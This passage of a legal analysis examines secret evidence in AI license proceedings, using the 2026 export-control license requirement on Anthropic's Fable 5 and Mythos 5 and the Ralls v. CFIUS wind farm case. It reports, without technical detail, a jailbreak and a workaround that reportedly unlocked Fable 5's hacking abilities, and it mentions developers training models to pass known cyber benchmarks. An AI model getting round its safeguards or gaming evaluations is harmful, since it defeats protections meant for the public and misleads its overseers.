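# Classified and Proprietary Evidence in AI License Proceedings

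## What an AI license denial rests on, and what due process asks

A license denial is an agency's refusal, suspension or withdrawal of a permission that a company needs by law. For a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), this might be permission to train, release or export a model. An agency that denies a license normally tells the company why and lets it answer the evidence. But some of the evidence about an advanced AI model may be secret, and US law on secret evidence developed through disputes over other subjects, including a wind farm, pilots' certificates and telephone networks.

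Suppose a developer applies for a license to release a finished model, and the agency refuses because the model failed a government test of its ability to break into computer networks. The agency's letter omits the tasks, the score, the pass mark and the version of the model tested. The developer's engineers suspect that the testers switched off a safeguard that every customer would have had in place. Even if they are right, they cannot show it without knowing what the testers did.

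As of early December 2026, no general US statute requires a license to train or release an AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) reports that lawmakers have proposed three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Congress has enacted none of them. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the AEI think-tank study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

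The executive branch has acted without a new statute. According to the legal research institute LawAI, in June 2026 it used export-control law to require a license for two Anthropic models, and a presidential order set up voluntary testing. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system based on a framework the administration had not published. The law on AI license denials therefore has to come from the Constitution, general administrative law and the way courts have applied both to other licenses.

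### Three kinds of withheld evidence

Which rules apply depends first on whose secret the evidence is, and on who must not see it.

| Evidence | Whose secret | Kept from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified government evidence | The government's | The developer, and anyone else without a clearance and a need to know | An intelligence report that a foreign group plans to misuse the model |
| Third-party trade secrets | A rival's or a private evaluator's | The developer and the public | An evaluator's unpublished test questions |
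| The applicant's own secrets | The developer's | Rivals and the public | Training methods, or the design of a safeguard |

Information becomes classified when an authorized official determines that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, sets three levels according to the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own test results do not become classified just because an official considers them dangerous. Nuclear weapons data are an exception. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the Atomic Energy Act makes such data "born secret" no matter who produces them, including academics. A developer that tests whether its model can help design a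 nuclear weapon could therefore produce restricted material itself.

A company cannot insist on a clearance to read the file, since the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one. An agency may also want to withhold an unclassified test, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass it. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it is not a national security reason, so the agency needs some other legal basis for withholding the test.

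Federal law defines a trade secret as business, financial, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A private evaluator's test set could qualify, and so could a rival's account of how it discovered a weakness common to several models. Officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authorization commit a federal crime. Mark and Scher also point to the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets, but that exemption concerns requests from the public and does not settle what a party to a licensing dispute may see.

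The applicant's own secrets cause the least trouble for due process, since the applicant already knows them. The difficulty is holding a hearing, publishing a decision or admitting a competitor to the case without revealing them.

A single evaluation report can contain intelligence about a likely attacker, an evaluator's questions and the developer's description of its safeguards. If an agency classifies the whole report, it restricts the developer's own description as tightly as the intelligence. The mix of classified and proprietary material will also depend on who does the testing. Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organizations, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Government testers are more likely to generate classified results, while private testers will have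 test sets and methods to protect.

### Whether the developer has something to lose

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone, including companies, of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law." A developer that wants to see the evidence behind a license denial must therefore first identify a liberty or property interest that the denial takes away. Lawyers call this a protected interest.

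Hoping for a license does not give an applicant a property interest in it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to rehire a teacher after a one-year contract, and the Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in the job. Such an interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement" from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute or a contract. A license already issued fits that definition much more easily. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident unless he posted security for the damages claimed. The state would not hear his evidence that he was not at fault. The Court held that Georgia could not take away an issued license without due process, and that a hearing was inadequate if it left out the central question of whether a court was likely to hold the driver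 liable.

Whether a first-time applicant has a protected claim to a license depends on how Congress writes the statute. If an agency must grant the license whenever a model meets fixed criteria, the developer can argue that meeting them creates an entitlement, but that argument mostly fails if the agency has discretion to refuse. Even where the criteria are fixed, the question is unsettled, because the Court remarked in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held that applicants for benefits, as opposed to people already receiving them, have a protected claim. An unpublished licensing framework further weakens the developer's argument, because the developer cannot claim to have met criteria it has never read.

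Mark and Scher call the due process concerns about AI approval rules "negligible," while advising regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. The advice is better than the adjective. "Negligible" may be fair for a refused first application under a discretionary statute, but it understates the problem once an agency withdraws permission for a model that customers already use. (They also discuss the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. A federal agency answers to the Fifth, with much the same procedural rules.)

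Developers today can also argue that a sudden order to stop looks more like revoking a license than refusing an application. Where no law requires a license, a company may release what it has built, and it already owns the model, the computers and the customer contracts. In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, the wind farm case, the court found a protected interest in property that a company had already bought.

### Notice, a chance to respond, and the Mathews test

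Once there is a protected interest, the core of due process is notice and an opportunity to respond at a meaningful time. How much of each the government owes varies. The usual method for deciding is the Mathews test, which Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out for the Supreme Court. A court weighs:

- the private interest that the government's action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedures will produce a mistaken deprivation, together with the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
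- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. He disputed part of the finding in writing. The agency stopped the benefits anyway, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to an evidentiary hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that written submissions before the cutoff were enough, with a full hearing available afterwards.

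Governments often cite the case as authority for giving less process, but its reasoning fits poorly with an agency's use of a secret file. Powell thought the risk of error tolerable partly because these decisions usually depended on routine reports by medical specialists. He also found an early hearing unnecessary in part because recipients could see the evidence. A recipient's representative had full access to the information the agency had used, and the agency sent out its reasons and a summary of the most relevant evidence before it stopped payments.

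Withholding a model evaluation removes that support. The developer in the opening example has notice of the conclusion that the model failed, but not of the facts behind it. It can respond only in general terms, by describing its safeguards and guessing which of them the testers doubted. Evaluations sometimes go wrong, and the people who built the model are often best placed to notice a faulty setup.

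Secrecy also distorts the weighing. A party would normally show that a safeguard is worth having by pointing to errors it would have caught. But the agency is withholding the material that might reveal an error, so the court has to estimate the risk largely from the agency's account of its own care. The government's interest goes well beyond administrative expense, because disclosure could expose an intelligence source or a working method of attack. The test is still useful because its middle factor covers substitute safeguards as well as additional ones. The main argument in most cases is over substitutes such as an unclassified summary, or a lawyer with a security clearance who reads the file but may not tell the client what it contains.

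The timing of the hearing is a separate issue from access to the evidence. In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing later. Back payments repair much of the damage for a benefit recipient who wins, but a developer cannot recover the months in which competitors released newer models. The developer therefore has a stronger claim than its size might suggest to some process before the denial takes effect. That claim will probably fail if the agency fears that the model will help someone make a weapon next week. The developer would still be entitled to a meaningful hearing afterwards, where the same dispute over access to the file would arise.

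### The record and the judge

Statutes add further requirements, chiefly through the *Administrative Procedure Act*. The original Act (1946) defines "license" broadly to include any agency permit, certificate, approval or "other form of permission," so calling an AI approval a clearance or an authorization would not take it outside the Act.

The Act also sets stricter requirements for withdrawing a license than for refusing one. When an agency turns down a written application, it generally owes only prompt notice with a brief statement of the grounds. Before it starts proceedings to revoke or suspend a license, it must give the holder written notice of the "facts or conduct which may warrant the action" and a chance to comply, unless the violation is willful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An agency worried about a dangerous model would surely invoke the safety exception,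 which excuses it from this statutory step but not from the Constitution's requirements.

The Administrative Procedure Act's strictest record rules apply when another statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing. The parties may then submit rebuttal evidence and conduct the cross-examination needed for a full disclosure of the facts, and the agency must base its decision only on the transcript, exhibits and filings. For initial licenses, the agency may take evidence in writing if doing so prejudices no party. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from these hearing requirements, and an agency might well claim that exemption for some AI decisions.

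Most licensing is less formal, but it still produces an administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), which concerned a refused bank charter, the Supreme Court told judges to review the existing record and not to build a new one in court. A judge then asks whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. That standard is lenient, but it still requires the agency to have examined the relevant data and drawn a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

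These rules are harder to apply when part of the record is closed, meaning that the agency and the judge can read it but the developer cannot. The developer cannot effectively cross-examine witnesses about evidence it has not seen. The Act directs courts to review the whole record or the parts that a party cites, and a party can cite only what it has seen. Judges also uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. This rule is meant to stop government lawyers from inventing better reasons later, but a developer that never learned the original grounds cannot tell whether they have changed.

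The judge can read the closed part alone (ex parte, in camera review) and see whether the evidence exists, whether it concerns the right model and whether it roughly matches the agency's description. But it takes an expert with a reason to look to notice that the testers used an outdated version, or that the scoring program counted refusals as successes. Courts also defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise, as the Supreme Court held in a 1983 case on nuclear waste, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*. That deference is easier to defend when an opponent has already challenged the science.

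### How the pending bills handle the file

Congress could settle much of this in a licensing statute. The most detailed text so far is the July 2026 version of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised. The July version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a cyber weapon.

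A provisional order could last up to 45 days and could be issued without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. For the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied" and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order.

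Read literally, the provision requires more than the Constitution ever has where classified evidence is involved. It contains no exception for intelligence or for another company's trade secrets. The drafters plainly considered secrecy elsewhere, since the same section allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex in reports to Congress. A Secretary holding sensitive intelligence would have to disclose it, build the case without it, or argue that the executive's general control over classified information overrides the text. That argument would lead directly to litigation, which the bill tightly limits early on. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A complaint that the Secretary withheld a file in one case does not easily fit that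 exception.

MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would go further and require approval before any release of an advanced model. That could leave a developer with a weaker constitutional claim to the evidence, because it would be applying for permission, whereas under FRONTIER the government would be stopping something the developer was otherwise free to do. As an applicant, the developer would be entitled to little unless the statute fixes the criteria for approval or grants access to the file.

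## The 2026 license requirement on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before it could let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had never applied export controls to an AI model before. Commerce showed Anthropic very little of its evidence and lifted the requirement after 18 days. This is the closest the United States has come to denying an AI license based on undisclosed evidence.

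### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

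That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported this in Fortune, in *The week that changed AI*, drawing on accounts from more than half a dozen people involved.

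The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," according to Axios' source at the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

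Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend foreign access, but formally it was a license requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the text, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The letter required a license for "sending or taking" either model out of the country and for "release of the model" to a foreign national, and it did not grant one. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licenses and served only the foreigners whom Commerce approved, but this was of little practical use for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

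Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly relented in a second letter. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, which first reported the letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives more of the text. Lutnick dropped the license requirement for organizations on an attached list and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks," and reserved the right to change the terms. The controls on Fable 5 remained. On June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. Nobody explained publicly how Anthropic had satisfied the government.

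### What the government knew and what Anthropic saw

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that Lutnick had given no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a particular kind of answer. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up the model's hacking abilities broadly. As the company understood it, the narrow jailbreak amounted to an ordinary request to check software for flaws.

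Anthropic reviewed a report, evidently Amazon's, that it believed was the basis of the directive. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response looked "way out of line" with the report's contents. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her to read it, but other specialists also doubted that the research showed a threat unique to Fable 5, according to CyberScoop.

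So Anthropic answered a document it had apparently obtained from a private company, on the assumption that the government was relying on the same one. Several reports suggest that the government had more evidence. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* credits Amazon and five other companies with a workaround that opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single jailbreak, so if Fox's account is right, the company rebutted only part of the case and did not know about the rest.

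There may also have been classified evidence. The Economist reported Senator Mark Warner's account of a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Rudd reportedly told him that Mythos, in an authorized test, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* cites The Economist for the quotation and dates the briefing to June 11. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* dates the test itself to June 11 and suggests that the remark supplies the missing reason for the letter.

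That last step is a guess. The public has the quotation only third-hand, and no official has said that Lutnick relied on the test. The test also concerned what Mythos can do, while the Amazon report concerned whether Fable's safeguards hold. Still, a flaw in the safeguards matters much more if the model behind them can break into classified networks, so an official who had heard Rudd's account might reasonably worry about a jailbreak that looked trivial to outsiders.

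Herrera and Nolan describe a Washington Post report of a separate concern about who was getting access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

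This possible evidence includes two of the kinds of secret described earlier. Amazon's report was another company's confidential research, and any NSA test results or intelligence about the telecommunications company would have been classified. Anthropic's public rebuttal addressed only Amazon's report. Anthropic could show that rival models found the same bugs, but that would not rebut a classified finding about Mythos itself or one of its customers.

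### The officials' account

David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the administration and Anthropic had found the Fable 5 jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and called the export control a last resort. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he also denied any connection with the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic, which included the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

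Others in the administration gave similar accounts. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a temporary pause would have prevented everything that followed. A senior official described "recklessness" to Fox Business, and multiple sources told the network that the government had made clear before the launch that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new presidential order on AI security. An official told Axios that Commerce left other companies' models alone because none of them had passed the level that Mythos set.

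Anthropic's side disputes much of this. A source close to the company told Fox that it never refused to fix anything, that senior staff took part from the start, and that the first call contained a demand but no details. Amodei and others did respond on the substance before the letter arrived, telling officials that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other models.

Even by the officials' account, Anthropic had more of a chance to comply than to dispute the finding. The demand to fix the flaw or withdraw the product assumed that the flaw was real and serious, which Anthropic denied. A few hours of phone calls might satisfy due process in an emergency, particularly if the company already had the main report, but they would count for much less if the decisive evidence was a classified test that nobody mentioned. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's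 office, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the developer had received the factual basis for the concern, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, by which Commerce tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government does not publish the letters, which often come before broader public restrictions.

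Letters imposing license requirements often concern particular buyers. A chip maker may need a license to sell to a certain Chinese company because of intelligence about that company, which the chip maker would have trouble rebutting even if it could read it. The June 12 letter instead covered two products and nearly every possible foreign user, so the facts in dispute included how Anthropic's own models behaved. This makes disclosure more valuable under the Mathews test than in the usual chip case.

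Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies, and it allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export." That wording fits an is-informed letter well. But the provision covers technologies the government has identified as essential to national security under subsection (a), and identifying them requires an interagency process with public notice and comment. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

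The second ground is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). It lets Commerce require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Because the regulation concerns where the model might end up, evidence about the customer list is more relevant than evidence of a jailbreak. Lutnick nonetheless applied the requirement to every foreign national, including those from allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and did not specify which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the risk in what was already public about the models' offensive abilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

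Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Customers type a request and receive an answer over the internet, and the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) never leave Anthropic's computers. Commerce stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Commerce could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review calls this reply weak, because Commerce does not count the release of compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though experts can partly reconstruct source code from it.

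Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for a cyber weapon. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access makes sense only as a precaution, in case Anthropic's safeguards fail to catch the dangerous answers. The letter's legality would then depend on how well the safeguards work, the question on which Anthropic saw the least government evidence. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

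### Where a developer can challenge an export letter

The Export Control Reform Act removes most of the usual ways to contest a licensing decision. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings, licenses and judicial review. A developer therefore can't rely on those provisions to get advance notice of a suspension or to sue over an arbitrary decision. Without such a lawsuit, Commerce may never have to assemble an administrative record and defend it in court.

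Under Commerce's regulations at 15 C.F.R. part 756, anyone directly and adversely affected by an administrative action of the department's export bureau may appeal in writing to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security within 45 days. The Under Secretary may hold an informal hearing but does not have to, and the action remains in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. The rules give the appellant no right to see the evidence. In this case, the Under Secretary would also have been reviewing a letter signed by a superior. With its main product offline, Anthropic was likely to prefer direct talks, and it sent technical staff to Washington within two days.

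Constitutional claims survive the exemption. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a suit by a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly to bar constitutional claims from court, and Section 4821 does not mention them. Anthropic could have argued that the letter deprived it of property in its contracts and its operating business without due process. It could also have raised the First Amendment, since some courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A due process claim would at least have forced the court to address the evidence, although the government would have answered that an emergency justified acting first.

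A court can also strike down an action that plainly exceeds the agency's statutory power, but the standard is hard to meet. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the exemption left only this narrow kind of review, and that the company would probably lose. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass." They still have a practical advantage for a party shut out of the file, because whether remote use counts as an export is mainly a question of law, which a challenger can argue without reading the secret evidence.

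### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to vacate the directive and signalling that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion based its case on a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that access to Fable counts as "informational materials," which another statute protects from certain trade restrictions.

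A customer has a weak claim to see the evidence. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's eligibility for public payments, and the residents asked for a hearing before they had to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and had harmed the residents only indirectly. Commerce would argue that Legion, too, was harmed only indirectly, because its contract lost its value when Lutnick regulated Anthropic.

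Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which gave the government another defense, that the case was moot. A court cannot decide a case once the dispute is over. When a gun manufacturer challenged the State Department's decisions on its exports, the D.C. Circuit (2007) found no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat them, dismissed the case as moot and vacated the lower court's opinion. The government also argued mootness in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), after the State Department stopped regulating exports of computer files for 3-D printed guns.

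Legion can reasonably answer with *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the government had taken a man off the no-fly list and assured the court that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the assurance did not rule out the same treatment if he did the same things again. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to revisit the controls if circumstances changed. Unless the June 30 notice withdrew that reservation, Commerce could send another letter at any time.

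It is unclear whether Legion pursued the case after June 30, and no court appears to have ruled on the directive as of early December 2026. If the case is moot, no judge may examine the evidence behind the directive. A short, severe restriction followed by a negotiated release is very hard to review, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason not to seek review.

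### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Fable 5 was supposed to test. The order told several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days, using standard tests to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models cross it after consulting other officials, and the agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

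Designation imposes no obligations on the developer. The order requires a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court.

Critics reply that the process is only partly voluntary, since developers can choose whether to hand over a model early but cannot opt out of the NSA's judgment of it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency has the final word, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An intelligence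 agency presumably knows more about real attacks, but it has less practice explaining itself to the companies it judges.

A designation alone probably gives a developer no due process claim. It takes away no permission, and the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that damage to reputation alone is not a loss of liberty or property. The legal analysis changes if another agency acts on the designation. For example, the NSA director might designate a model and withhold the scores as inappropriate to share, and Commerce might then send the developer an is-informed letter that cites the designation. The benchmark result would be the main evidence for a license requirement, and the developer would know only that the model had failed.

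A company may also comply with the government without any formal decision. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called the limit a short-term step. Mayer Brown describes the episode without naming OpenAI. A company cannot appeal a request, so whatever test results prompted it never have to meet even the weak standards that apply to an export letter.

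### The framework that nobody has published

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10.

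Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The government first produced 132 pages, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly everything of interest in them blacked out. On October 30 the government refused to release the core documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The index of withheld material lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

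The government claims three exemptions for those seven pages. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within the government. Exemption 5 looks weakest for a finished framework, because it protects the advice that officials exchange before a decision. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that it generally does not cover the policy an agency finally adopts. The government might answer that the text was still a draft, which is how Forlini's sources described it on August 4. The classification claim is stronger, because judges seldom overrule officials on what would harm national security. But the government will have to explain how it showed a classified document to companies at a meeting, unless everyone there held a clearance or saw an unclassified version.

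The administration has said little to defend the secrecy, and Forlini found it unclear whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because its tasks could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA thinks a model can carry out, and developers could train their models to pass it. These arguments apply much less to the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens if a company disagrees.

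Several critics have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country cannot regulate its most important technology by "secret, voluntary rules." *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc." *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules over the open-source developers whom officials largely left out. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption, as well as mistakes that outsiders might have caught.

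The complaint about mistakes is the most relevant to licensing. A developer that knows the criteria can challenge a bad test result even if the test stays secret, for example by showing that the NSA assessed a version of the model the developer never meant to release. Without the criteria, the developer cannot tell which facts would matter. Protect Democracy also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework, and the government withheld everything it found. A foreign hacker would learn nothing useful from a list of statutes, but a developer would need one to know whether the government could ever make the voluntary review compulsory.

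## Ralls v. CFIUS and the right to the unclassified evidence

Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June license requirement, so no court decided whether Commerce owed it the evidence. The nearest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls Corporation to sell four unbuilt wind farms it had recently acquired in Oregon, for national security reasons that he did not explain. Ralls sued, and the court held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence behind such an order and let it respond. The court allowed the government to withhold everything classified, and Ralls still had to give up the wind farms.

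### Wind farms beside a bombing range

Ralls was an American company, but its two owners were Chinese nationals who held senior posts in the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer whose products include wind turbines. Ralls looked for American sites where it could install those turbines and demonstrate them to the US industry. In March 2012 it bought four companies that had already secured what a wind farm needs before construction, including local land rights, contracts to sell the power and permits for specific turbine sites. These interests were worth $6 million, according to the court record.

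Three of the sites lay within seven miles of restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing. The fourth was inside that airspace and remained there after Ralls moved it at the Navy's request. Government lawyers later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace, so location alone probably did not explain the government's concern.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses for national security risks. Filing was voluntary, and companies could file before or after a deal closed. Ralls filed in late June, three months after its purchase, once it learned that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review. It submitted a 25-page notice, answered questions and gave a presentation. According to Ralls, officials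 never told it what worried them or showed it what they had read.

On July 25 CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building, clear its equipment from the sites and stay away. A second order on August 2 also barred Ralls from selling the companies until it had removed everything, including concrete foundations, and given CFIUS ten business days to object. President Obama replaced these orders with his own on September 28. He gave Ralls 90 days to sell, and the Treasury Department announced that the ban also covered Ralls's owners, subsidiaries and affiliates. The President cited "credible evidence" that Ralls "might take action that threatens to impair the national security." Ralls could learn from this statutory language only that the President had made the finding the law required, not the facts behind it.

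### Why the bar on judicial review did not stop the lawsuit

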